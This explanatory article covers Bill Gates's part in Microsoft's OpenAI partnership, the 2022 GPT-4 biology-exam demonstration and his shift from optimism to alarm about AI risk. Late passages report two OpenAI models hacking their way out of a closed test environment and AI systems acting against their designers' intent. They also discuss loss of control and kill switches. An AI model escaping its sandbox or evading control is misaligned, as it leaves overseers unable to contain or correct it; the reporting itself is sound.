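# Bill Gates's role in Microsoft's AI strategy and his views on AI risk

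## Gates's part in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and the 2022 biology exam

Bill Gates founded Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975 and was its chief executive until 2000. He left the board in 2020 but continued to advise the company part-time while working mostly for the Gates Foundation, the charity he chairs. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Gates has followed OpenAI's research firsthand since 2016. He has also written about the dangers of AI for the general public. He was optimistic in 2023, but Olson (2026) reported in *Scoop* that three years later he wrote as a critic, dismayed by security incidents and weak regulation.

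OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its best-known products use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write and summarise. OpenAI released one of these models, GPT-4, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, which first ran on an older model, GPT-3.5.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can learn any task or subject, as Gates defined it in his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, where he also called it "strong AI". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

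### The first meetings and the first billion dollars

Microsoft had no part in OpenAI's founding. Hours after OpenAI's launch, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive since 2014, sent his team a message asking whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the message among documents from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business was already a donor to OpenAI. Nadella then approached Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders and later its chief executive, and in November 2016 the two organisations announced that OpenAI would use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as its main provider of computing.

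Gates started meeting the OpenAI team in the same year. In Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he recalled seeing a robotic arm, software that played the video game Dota, and the early language model GPT-2. Even when OpenAI had developed GPT-3, he doubted that a language model could learn from a biology book as a person does, keeping the knowledge in a form that would help invent new medicines.

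Gates explained his doubt to the Forbes journalist Alex Konrad in February 2023. He had thought that language models would hit a ceiling unless programmers gave them an explicit representation of knowledge and explicit symbolic logic. Older systems designed that way store facts and rules in a form that people can inspect, and they derive new facts by applying the rules. Training a language model instead adjusts a vast number of numerical settings, and nobody can readily locate a given fact among them. OpenAI's researchers argued that new abilities would emerge as the models grew, and Gates told Konrad that they eventually won him over.

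They had not yet done so in 2019, when Microsoft was considering a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Nadella has twice described what Gates thought of the plan. In an interview reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (2026), he remembered Gates saying, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars." Nadella introduced the remark by pointing out that OpenAI was a nonprofit, and Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* gives that structure as the main reason for the warning. Nadella gave a different reason in sworn testimony for the Musk case. According to GeekWire, he said that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build its AI in-house.

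The two reasons are compatible, and Gates's technical doubts may well have been behind both, although Nadella mentions them in neither account. The nonprofit objection was weaker than it sounds, because in 2019 OpenAI had set up a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit so that it could pay investors a limited return. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote to colleagues that July that the cap exceeded the size of 90% of public companies and that she did not find it very constraining. She expected Microsoft to make its money mainly from OpenAI's spending on Azure.

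Others at Microsoft had also doubted OpenAI. A year earlier Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning just a supplier of chips. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough towards AGI. Scott changed his mind after studying how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. In June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Gates that the gap had made him "very, very worried", and Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal. Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision, because they judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than the alternatives.

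The investment was large enough to need the board's approval, and Gates was still a director. Neither account records how he voted. Nadella has said it "was not that hard to convince anyone" that the field mattered, which suggests that the warning did not lead to organised resistance. He told the story six years later, after the investment had paid off, so the exact words are less reliable than the general point, which his testimony supports.

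### The biology exam

By mid-2022 OpenAI was developing GPT-4 and kept showing Gates its progress. In Episode 02 (2023) of his podcast, *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates*, he said that he had thought of the software as "kind of an idiot savant" without practical use. So in June he said he would pay no attention until the model could get a 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam. AP courses teach university-level material to American secondary-school students, and each ends in a standard exam.

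Gates wrote in his March 2023 essay that he chose the biology exam because it asks students to think critically, not just recall facts. He also required the model to answer questions that OpenAI had not specifically trained it to answer. He told Konrad that a pass would prove the model could "represent things in a deeply abstract form" and was doing more than statistics. For comparison, he cited the sentence generators he had written as a young programmer, which put random nouns and verbs into a template and occasionally produced something that sounded sensible. He guessed that the challenge would occupy OpenAI for two or three years.

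It took about three months. In late August Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked to give Gates a demonstration, and in early September they brought an early version of GPT-4 to his house. The model answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from the exam correctly, then wrote answers to six open-ended questions. The real exam has the same number of each. An outside expert scored the test and awarded a 5, which Gates equated with an A or A+ in a college course. In 2025 Gates said that the model's one bad miss involved mathematics, a weak point of those early models. The model had done so well by then that the guests first suspected they were wrong themselves.

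Someone then asked the model a question with no set answer: "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given, though the audience was already impressed and had nothing to compare it against. He came away certain that he had seen the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he first saw in 1980 and which became the basis of Windows. In the 2025 podcast he said that evening was when he realised "the age of cheap intelligence" was beginning.

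Gates says about thirty people were present. He names Altman and Brockman. Windows Central's *Bill Gates continues to 'backstage' manage Microsoft despite official departure*, which retells a 2024 Business Insider report, adds Nadella. Two other people support parts of the story. Sal Khan, who runs the online-learning charity Khan Academy, says that OpenAI approached him that summer about its new model, and that he heard only later, from OpenAI, that Gates had set the challenge. Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, recalls Gates mentioning in a meeting that the OpenAI team had recently been at his house with a new model. Neither man claims to have attended the dinner, and neither gives a score. The 59 out of 60 and the expert's mark therefore come only from Gates, and his essay does not name the expert.

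### What a score of 5 can show

OpenAI later published exam results that make Gates's account plausible. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the finished model's AP Biology score as 5, which placed it in roughly the top 15% of human candidates. GPT-3.5 had scored a 4 on the same exam, so by that measure the improvement was smaller than the astonishment at Gates's house would suggest. GPT-4 also did poorly on some other tests. It scored only a 2 on both AP English exams, and its rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was below that of 95% of human competitors.

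Contamination may inflate any such score. Researchers use the term for cases where test questions, with or without answers, are in the training text, so the model can reproduce them. OpenAI checked for this by removing spaces and symbols from each exam question, picking three 50-character stretches at random, and searching the training data for an exact match. It then scored each exam with and without the matching questions and reported the lower result. This method finds copied questions but can miss reworded ones, as OpenAI acknowledged, and material from a biology course that generations of students have discussed online exists in many wordings. The published checks also concern OpenAI's own set of exams, whereas the exam used at Gates's house has not been published.

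Khan later told Gates that OpenAI had come to him because it wanted to make the model "really good at AP Biology", and that it had asked to use Khan Academy's large collection of questions for that exam "to either evaluate or train". According to Gizmodo, he also said that Altman and Brockman wanted their AI to be able to pass traditional standardised exams. OpenAI stated in its technical report that it did no specific training for the exams it reported. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI used Khan's questions only for testing, but Khan does not say how it used them. This matters because Gates had asked for evidence of something broader than the ability to pass a particular kind of exam. A model that had practised on thousands of AP questions would still have done something remarkable, but that narrower ability is what it would have learned.

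Even a clean score is weaker evidence of ability for a language model than for a student. An examiner can infer from a student's 5 that the student has related abilities the exam doesn't test, because those abilities tend to occur together in people. A language model was trained on far more text than any student has read and reaches its answers differently, so the same inference may fail. In the 2025 podcast, Bubeck made this point about the American medical licensing exam, which he considers a great test for people but a poor one for AI. Khan told Masters of Scale's *Meet your kid’s new AI tutor* that the model he tried in the summer of 2022 could act as a strong tutor but still made mathematical errors and invented facts. Gates also acknowledged limits, telling Konrad in early 2023 that the technology was nowhere near scientific invention, though he thought that possible within five or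 ten years. A biology exam also doesn't test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves badly, as a safety evaluation would.

Gates was right that the model did more than fill in sentence templates. The conversations after the exam support this better than its 59 correct answers do, because memory alone is a poor explanation for what it did in them. Khan asked it to explain why an answer was correct, then why the other options were wrong, and then to write ten new questions of the same type, and he found the results good. Bubeck had spent a year trying to prove mathematically that models of this design could never reason. He brought Gates and a colleague a problem that he believed no language model could solve. Gates suggested trying the new model, and it solved the problem immediately.

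### Bing, Copilot and the question of influence

Microsoft and OpenAI were negotiating a further investment in the summer of 2022, before the dinner, and Microsoft committed $10 billion in January 2023. It put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine in February. In March it announced versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, for several business products. Scott Guthrie, a senior Microsoft executive, said the company would "infuse this AI deeply throughout all of our applications".

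The extent of Gates's role in this came into dispute in 2024, when Business Insider published a report based on interviews with current and former Microsoft executives. According to Quartz's summary, Gates advised Nadella on AI strategy, reviewed products, recruited senior executives and helped manage the relationship with OpenAI. One executive said that Nadella and his team "lean on Gates very significantly" and seek his opinion before every major change. Another person described Gates and Altman as good friends. The executives also credited Gates with brokering the partnership. Windows Central's summary also describes two memos from Gates to Microsoft's leaders. In the first, written before the partnership, he described "AI agents", assistants that would act on a user's behalf. In the second, written after the GPT-4 demonstration, he listed uses such as reading and summarising email. Nadella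 then pressed his teams to build AI into products across the company.

Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw called the portrayal of Gates as "pulling strings" fundamentally inaccurate, in a statement quoted by Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train*. The magazine itself held that Gates had set the direction decades ago, with the software agents he imagined in his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, but that others were now leading Microsoft's AI work. Sceptics usually credit Nadella and Scott with the partnership. *Going Full Send on AI and the (Positive) Impact of AI*, a No Priors podcast interview with Scott, introduced him as the driving force behind Microsoft's AI strategy. Even the Windows Central article that reports Gates's influence says that Scott brokered the deal.

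The evidence for these claims differs a good deal in quality:

- **Statements by Gates and Nadella.** Gates told Konrad in 2023 that he spent perhaps 10% of his time with Microsoft's product groups and that Nadella was "super nice about getting input from me" on technology. He also said that he had given OpenAI feedback over the summer of 2022. Nadella's contribution is the story of the 2019 warning. Both men speak from memory, but Nadella had little to gain by inventing a disagreement with the company's founder, and he repeated the substance of it under oath.
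- **Documents from the lawsuits.** Scott's email of June 2019 is the clearest written trace of Gates in the affair. It proves that the people making the decision kept him informed. In GeekWire's account of the messages from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him, the Microsoft figures are Nadella, Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith. Gates does not appear. Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits to support his case, however, and a conversation by telephone or over dinner leaves no email.
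- **Anonymous executives.** The recruiting, the constant consultation and the brokering rest on people whom Business Insider did not name, so readers cannot judge how close they were to the decisions.

The claim that Gates brokered the partnership is the weakest. Nadella approached Altman in 2016, and in 2019 Nadella and Scott pushed through an investment that Gates advised against. Gates may have helped to maintain good relations, since he knew Altman well and had been visiting OpenAI for years, but that is less than arranging the partnership. The claim that he advises on products is much sounder, because Gates says so himself. The executive who said that Microsoft's leaders always ask for his opinion may be right, but that would not make Gates the hidden head of the company, since in 2019 they asked for his opinion and invested anyway.

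### His position and the partnership today

Gates's formal role appears to have shrunk. When Nadella became chief executive, he asked Gates to spend 30% of his time as a technical adviser, and by 2023 Gates said he was spending about 10%. That year, The Information found him listed on Microsoft's internal chart of top managers, though not as an employee. Shaw replied that Gates's role had not changed in recent years and that the chart lists anyone who needs access to internal resources. Business Insider's 2024 report is the latest detailed account of what he does there, and it is unclear whether the arrangement still stands in 2026.

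His shareholding is even harder to establish. Microsoft's 2019 proxy statement, an annual notice that lists directors' holdings, put it at about 103 million shares, or 1.3% of the company. He left the board a few months later, and US rules do not require outside shareholders with less than 5% to disclose their holdings. If he has kept any of that stake, he profits when Microsoft's AI business does well. This possible financial interest is relevant both to his praise of the technology and to his calls for governments to restrain it.

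The partnership has loosened. Fortune (2026) described clashes over computing capacity, intellectual property and customers. A restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with 27% of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $135 billion. As of 2026, the agreement is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft is developing its own frontier models, as Gates had recommended in 2019.

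## The 2023 essays: why Gates thought the risks manageable

Gates had worried about advanced AI for years before GPT-4. In January 2015 he told Reddit users that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". That month he told the technology journalist Steven Levy that AI posed two threats. One was that machines would replace workers faster than societies could adjust. He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years, but thought it could be within twenty or thirty. The other was strong AI that controlled resources and had goals in conflict with human ones. In Levy's *Bill Gates on Mobile Banking, Connecting the World and AI* (2015), he called both "very worthy of study and time" but did not want to stop or slow AI research because of them. He still felt closer to Elon Musk and Bill Joy than to Google, although Joy, a computer scientist, had argued in 2000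 for halting research in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology.

He held much the same combination of views in 2023, when he wrote two essays on AI for Gates Notes, his personal website.

### The March essay: the promise of AI and the problem of control

*The Age of AI has Begun* appeared on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gates wrote it largely as a philanthropist. Five million children under five die every year, nearly all of them born in poor countries, and Gates found it hard to imagine a better use of AI than saving children's lives. He expected AI to take over paperwork from health workers, help people who never see a doctor work out how serious their illness is, and speed up the search for drugs. In education, he predicted that within five to ten years software would tailor lessons to each pupil and notice when a pupil was losing interest. Office workers would get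 help with their email and eventually a personal agent that reads what they read and works across all their devices. People freed from such work could teach, care for patients and support the elderly, jobs he thought software would never do.

Gates thought market forces would more likely work against the poorest than help them, so he wanted governments and charities to pay for AI that served the poor. He also wanted careful testing and regulation of medical AI, even though that would delay it.

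Only a short part of the essay concerns danger. Gates expected developers to fix most technical faults of the current models, such as invented hotels and wrong answers in mathematics, in less than two years. He gave a few sentences to misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI, and asked governments to work with companies on limiting it. Then he turned to loss of control, a situation in which AI systems pursue goals against human interests and people cannot stop them. Could a machine decide that humans are a threat, or simply stop caring about them? "Possibly," he wrote, but the problem was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. He reasoned as follows:

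1. Superintelligence is coming. Signals in the brain travel at 1/100,000th of the speed of signals in a silicon chip. Once developers have a general learning algorithm and run it at a computer's speed, they will have an AGI that can do everything a brain can, without practical limits on its memory or speed. That could take a decade or a century.
2. Such a system will probably be able to set its own goals, and these may conflict with humanity's. Gates asked whether people should try to prevent strong AI altogether, and left the question open.
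3. The breakthroughs of the previous months had not brought strong AI substantially closer. AI still did not control the physical world and could not set its own goals. A chatbot had told a New York Times journalist that it wanted to become human, but Gates saw no meaningful independence in that.
4. The danger was therefore no more pressing than before, although it would become so with time.

This conclusion is mild, because someone who thinks that superintelligence could be ten years away can call it no more urgent than last year and still consider it urgent. The weak point in Gates's argument is the claim that GPT-4 had changed so little. His evidence shows that GPT-4 was not strong AI, but a system without goals of its own can still be a large step towards one that has them. His definitions also fit the model badly. He described the AI behind ChatGPT as able to get better at chat but unable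 to learn other tasks, yet six months earlier he had watched GPT-4 pass the biology exam he had set as a test of broader ability.

Some readers doubted the claim at the time. In a thread about the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk, one commenter wrote that "we may have AGI soon", though it would still be narrow in many ways. Another pointed to Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, where the expected date of AGI had recently moved closer, to about ten years away. That date roughly matched the start of Gates's own range, but the forecasters had changed their estimates during the months that he thought had made no substantial difference. Bubeck, the Microsoft researcher whose problem the early GPT-4 had solved, also saw more in the model than Gates did. In March 2023, he and his colleagues published a study of it titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

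Musk was ruder in his response to one of Gates's early essays on language models. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quotes him: "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." Musk said he remembered this from early meetings with Gates. The remark contains no argument, and Musk was about to become a competitor of OpenAI through his own AI company, xAI. Gates has admitted that he misjudged language models, but his mistake was to expect too little of them.

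Gates credited three books with shaping his thinking about strong AI, and noted that their authors disagree with one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people could pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results. *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes a range of futures with advanced AI, several of them bad. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who turned to brain research, is much less worried, and argues in *A Thousand Brains* that intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to survive or dominate. Gates did not say whom he found most convincing, but he seems closest to Bostrom in expecting that strong AI will probably set its own goals.

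### The statement on extinction

Between the two essays, Gates took a public position on existential risk by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The American nonprofit published it on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Other signatories include Altman, Microsoft's Kevin Scott and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

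A person could sign that sentence without thinking extinction likely or committing to any particular policy. Still, Gates, who had spent two decades and a great deal of money on global health, had agreed to rank this danger with pandemics. That is hard to reconcile with the common description of him in 2023 as someone who did not take such fears seriously.

### The July essay: five risks and his answers

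Six weeks later, on 11 July, *The risks of AI are real but manageable* covered the worries Gates heard most often. He kept returning to three ideas: many of the problems have a historical precedent, AI can help manage many of the harms it causes, and countries will need to adapt old laws and adopt new ones.

Gates began with deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI. A parent might get a voice message in which their child seems to beg for ransom money, or a video of a candidate robbing a bank might spread on the morning of an election. Gates was "guardedly optimistic" for two reasons. Most people had learned to distrust emails from supposed Nigerian princes, and they could learn to distrust videos too. Software could also detect fakes, and Intel and DARPA, the American military's research agency, were working on it. He expected forgers and detectors to keep overtaking each other.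 These defenses have limits. In his own election example, the news media and the campaign would take hours to expose the video, and some people would already have voted.

On cyberattacks, Gates explained that hackers look for flaws in software by trying one potential weakness after another. AI would help them write better code and use public information about people to write more convincing fraudulent messages. Defenders could use the same tools, but they would have to find and repair flaws before hackers exploited them. Gates hoped the security industry would expand its efforts but gave no evidence that it would.

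Gates compared AI's effect on jobs with that of the personal computer, and thought it would be less dramatic than that of the Industrial Revolution. Word processors had changed office work without ending it. He expected AI mainly to make people more efficient over the next few years, and thought governments and businesses should support and retrain workers who lost out.

The fourth risk was that AI repeats human prejudices and makes things up. Gates traced both faults to the way language models predict words. A model trained mostly on text about male doctors, for example, will describe doctors as men. Some researchers thought invented facts were an inherent problem of such models. Gates disagreed and called OpenAI's work on the problem promising. In the meantime, he thought users should check what AI told them.

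Finally, Gates addressed the fear that students would let AI write their essays. He compared this to the 1970s and 1980s, when some mathematics teachers feared that calculators would stop pupils learning arithmetic, while others used them to concentrate on the thinking behind it. He described an English teacher, Cherie Shields, whose students used ChatGPT for outlines and feedback, and suggested that classes check the facts in articles written by AI. He admitted that educational software mostly helped students who were already motivated, so it could widen the gap between them and the rest.

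Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, pointed out that Gates did not discuss the workers in Kenya whom an OpenAI contractor had paid less than $2 an hour, or the writers who were suing OpenAI and Meta for training models on their books. Henshall also noted that Gates still owned part of Microsoft.

Gates deliberately made a much larger omission. He wrote that he was dealing only with risks that were "already present or soon will be", and not with AI that could learn any subject or task. He repeated his questions from March about a "super AI" with goals of its own, but added that thinking about them should not come at the expense of more immediate problems. His claim that the risks were manageable therefore covered deepfakes, hacking, jobs, bias and homework, and he did not argue that people could manage superintelligence. Pringle described the essay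 as "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity", but Gates had set those fears aside without saying whether they were justified.

Biological weapons belonged among the nearer risks, because they are a form of misuse and do not require superintelligence. But Gates mentioned them only once, in a sentence about terrorists who would keep working if everyone else paused.

### The argument over a pause

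That sentence was part of his reply to a proposal he had opposed since the spring. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated the day after his March essay, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field. The letter cites Bubeck's study of GPT-4 and two of the three books Gates had recommended, Bostrom's and Tegmark's.

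Gates and the signatories disagreed largely about the burden of proof. The signatories wanted developers to have good grounds for believing the risks were manageable before building more powerful systems. Gates was willing to let development continue because of how earlier technologies had turned out.

Gates first replied publicly in early April, in an interview with Rigby (2023) for Reuters. He said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. A month later he told ABC News that pausing only the "good guys" would probably be self-defeating, because others would get ahead and could use AI for cyberattacks. Bove (2023) noted that Hinton also opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would continue if America stopped and that it is very hard to verify whether anyone is doing the research. This objection is serious because the signatories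 asked for a pause that was verifiable and included "all key actors", but did not explain in their letter how anyone would check on a laboratory in another country.

Gates's argument in July was weaker. He wrote that people should not try to stop others from "implementing new developments in AI", because criminals would keep making new tools and defenders had to keep up. But the signatories had not asked anyone to stop using AI. Security teams could have kept using GPT-4 during a pause, and few criminals could afford to train a larger model. His argument is stronger for hostile governments, which have the money to do so.

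Gates did want some international control. He feared that governments would race to build AI for cyberattacks, each afraid of falling behind. He suggested a global body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. He gave the idea one sentence and did not say what inspectors would look at or what powers they would have. Such a body would face the verification problem that he and Hinton had raised against the pause. He might have answered that an agency, unlike a six-month pause, would not have to work at once and could be built up over years without stopping anyone's research.

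### How far the precedents reach

Two days after the March essay, the blogger Axbom (2023) asked what precedent made Gates believe that governments would succeed, and complained that he had not said what they needed to do. Gates offered several precedents in July, most prominently the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and instead of banning cars, people adopted speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and laws against drunk driving.

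Gates's comparison with cars requires only that people learn from a dangerous technology's failures and write rules that remove much of the harm and keep most of the benefit. AI does not otherwise have to resemble a car. Nobody in 1900 could have written a modern traffic code, because nobody yet knew how people would drive, and lawmakers who tried to foresee every harm from AI in 2023 would have guessed badly too. The argument works well for biased answers, AI-written homework and most deepfakes, since each failure is limited and a country can change its first rules if they are wrong.

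"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also cited precedents, naming human cloning and the modification of inherited human genes as technologies that society had held back. History therefore does not settle whether to regulate a technology as it spreads or to stop it first, and the choice depends on how bad the early failures could be.

The United States had no national safety standards for new cars until the late 1960s, about half a century after mass production began, and a great many people died in the meantime. Society could bear this and learn from it because each crash killed only a few people. If the first failure is irreversible, as losing control of a superintelligence could be, rules written afterwards come too late. Gates's only reply in the text is that he was not writing about superintelligence. That is fair for superintelligence, but it does not address an engineered pandemic, which could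 also do irreversible harm and which he had not excluded.

Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for such dangers, because governments could not wait for a nuclear war and then learn from it. Gates credited the nonproliferation regime, for all its faults, with preventing the all-out war his generation had feared. Fear of retaliation may deserve more of the credit, but it would do little to restrain an AI system or a terrorist. Hinton also thought that rivals could develop AI in secret far more easily than nuclear weapons.

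Even for the nearer risks, the argument from precedent depends on lawmakers keeping up. Gates had written in March that innovations would come much faster than they did after the invention of the microprocessor, and he told ABC in May that American regulators were already falling behind. His main response in July was to urge governments to build up expertise and move fast. He had abandoned the argument by August 2026, when he said that recent improvements in AI had far surpassed his expectations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

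## The 2026 warnings: why Gates now says the world needs more time

Gates gradually lost his confidence in precedent. In December 2024 he reviewed *The Coming Wave*, a book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who by then ran Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman argues that AI and biotechnology will become cheap and spread widely, as useful inventions nearly always have. He says governments must contain them, even though there is little historical evidence that they can. Gates recommended the book above any other on AI, but he remained an optimist.

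In his January 2026 annual letter, Gates named two main dangers: terrorists might use open-source AI to make a biological weapon, and AI might disrupt the job market. In July 2023 he had mentioned biological weapons only once, in passing, though he had worried about epidemics for much longer. Osmonbekov (2026) recalls in *'A billion deaths'* that Gates warned in a 2015 talk that the world was not ready for a fast-spreading disease, and that after COVID-19 he wrote a book on preventing pandemics.

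### The August essay

On 26 August, Gates published nearly 6,000 words under the heading "The turbulent AI era is here". In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) asked for a plan to make the good outweigh the bad. The journalist Stu Bykofsky reprinted a shorter version under the title *Guest essay*.

Gates wrote that the move into the AI era would be one of the most turbulent times in history even if it went well, and that the world was not preparing for it. He wished the benefits could come quickly and the problems later, but said both were arriving together. He warned that the people who most needed time to adjust had the least, such as an accounting worker whose employer brings in a bot, or someone earning $20 an hour who loses the job to a $10-an-hour robot.

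People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies often point to America's move from farm work to office work. Gates thinks the comparison misleads for two reasons:

- **Speed.** The move off the farms took several generations. AI can spread much faster than even the personal computer did, he told Congress in December, because it runs on existing hardware, takes instructions in ordinary language and adapts to its users.
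- **Substitution.** Former farm workers' children found jobs that required human thinking, which no machine could supply. AI can supply it. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Gates expects "far fewer" new jobs than today's total employment unless governments intervene.

The second reason matters more. A fast transition would be painful, but it could still end with most people in new jobs. If AI can do the new jobs too, displaced workers may have nowhere to go. The severity depends on how much work people still do better than machines, and Gates thinks some such work may remain. For example, he expects cheaper software to create new demand for software engineers, as long as people remain better at tasks such as design.

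He also thinks people underestimate AI because they remember its silly mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Researchers are fixing these quickly with models that check their own work, and he expects AI to soon be substantially better than people at many tasks.

### Three harms, and the question of control

The essay covers three kinds of harm, beginning with lost jobs. Gates writes that American unemployment reached roughly 25% in 1933 and then fell as the economy recovered. AI may not push unemployment that high, he says, but jobs lost to AI will not return when the economy recovers. Entry- and mid-level jobs are most at risk, while most of the new jobs require skills that take years to learn. He expects sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first affected, and robots to begin competing for some physical work in construction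 and hospitality by the end of the decade.

Gates's warning about jobs is mainly a forecast. He cites a fall in employment among young workers, but not their older colleagues, in the occupations most exposed to AI. But in September he said that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, according to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026). He wants governments to act anyway, because retraining and welfare programmes take years to build and would come too late if governments waited for mass unemployment.

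The second harm is misuse. Instructions for making bombs, computer viruses and biological weapons were online long before AI was widely used, but AI makes them easier to find and carry out, even for criminals with little skill. In cybersecurity, Gates wrote, nobody had managed to separate harmful uses of AI from benign ones, and attackers were gaining abilities faster than defenders could fix weaknesses. He also worried that governments could use autonomous weapons to kill without a human decision, and could monitor and manipulate public opinion more cheaply.

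The third harm is to children. Gates had few friends as a boy in Seattle and had to work hard, with his mother's help, to learn to get along with different kinds of people. He doubts he would have made the effort with an AI companion, which is always available, never gets angry and never pushes its user into anything uncomfortable. He quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who compares children to young trees that need exposure to wind. Haidt was writing about social media, and Gates's childhood is a single case, so Gates offers less evidence here than for the other two harms.

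Gates treats loss of control as an extension of misuse. He wrote that AI systems, and not only the people using them, would eventually have the power to harm people, and that these systems already act occasionally in ways their designers did not intend. He told Axios that the warning lights for AI control, cybersecurity, biology and human relationships were "flashing either yellow or red".

### What he told reporters that week

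Gates was blunter when he spoke to Axios, saying that AI's good effects were arriving rather slowly and that the bad ones, apart from robots, were imminent. He saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course, which he believes governments can still change. He blamed both American parties and found neither knowledgeable or thoughtful about AI.

In a New York Times interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates said that people who understand the technology are "very worried" in private. He said they tell one another to keep quiet because such talk is bad for "the next trillion dollars we're trying to raise". Gates knows many of these people, and he mentioned several company leaders by name to Axios, but outsiders cannot check what they told him in private. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of the risks publicly, and Gates complained in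 remarks reported by TechSpot that people were "attacking the person who's the most open about the downsides".

Gates spoke out because AI was progressing unexpectedly fast and because companies had ignored milestones that they once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for biological weapons. Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the essay that OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment.

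### The warnings of September and December

Olson reported that by October Gates was planning a "comeback tour" for AI safety. His language had already become much stronger. On 27 September he said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that cause "a billion deaths". Two days later, on Ezra Klein's podcast for The New York Times, he called it "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near" and said that it made nuclear weapons "look like nothing".

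He told Klein that AI had crossed two thresholds early in the year. One was in cyberattacks, where models were finding security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than twenty years. He pointed to the series of releases leading up to Mythos, an Anthropic model. The other was in biology. He said small groups could now use the latest AI tools to design a new pathogen, perhaps one worse than smallpox, a task that used to take the resources of a state. Gates was describing what a determined group could do. He did not estimate how likely anyone was to try or to succeed, and a billion deaths is his idea of the worst case.

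The September interviews also show that Gates considers misuse an "imminent risk" and loss of control a more distant one. This is partly why he thinks a kill switch for shutting down an AI system in an emergency would not be enough. If someone is quietly using a model to design a virus, the authorities have to find out before they can shut the model down, so they need records of how people use the models.

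At an Axios summit in San Francisco on 3 December, Gates gave another reason to distrust an off switch. *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality* (Bragg, 2026) reported his prediction that a significant cyberattack would make the news every week for the next several years. He expects countries to rely on AI to guard their banks and electrical grids against such attacks. Switching that AI off could cut power to hospitals and leave a country without its cyber defences. He hoped that a series of incidents would get the United States to "wake up".

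### Reserved work and a tax on machines

Gates wants more time, but he doubts that anyone will slow AI down. In August he wrote that he would probably support a "credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally" but did not expect to see one. In the week of the summit, Randi Weingarten, who leads one of America's two big teachers' unions, demanded an immediate pause in developing the most dangerous systems, but Gates did not. His two main economic proposals would slow the replacement of workers while developers kept improving the technology.

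Under the first, society would keep some work for people even if machines could do it. Gates calls this work Human Reserved. One reason to reserve a job is economic. A 55-year-old who has worked in construction all his life cannot simply take a job in a care home and expect to find it fulfilling. Another reason is that some tasks call for a person. A robot could tell a patient that a disease is incurable, but Gates wrote that "it shouldn't." Some jobs would remain reserved, while AI would enter others gradually over years or decades. In education and mental health care, a person would be in charge and use AI to do more. By December, Gates was listing teaching among the jobs to reserve.

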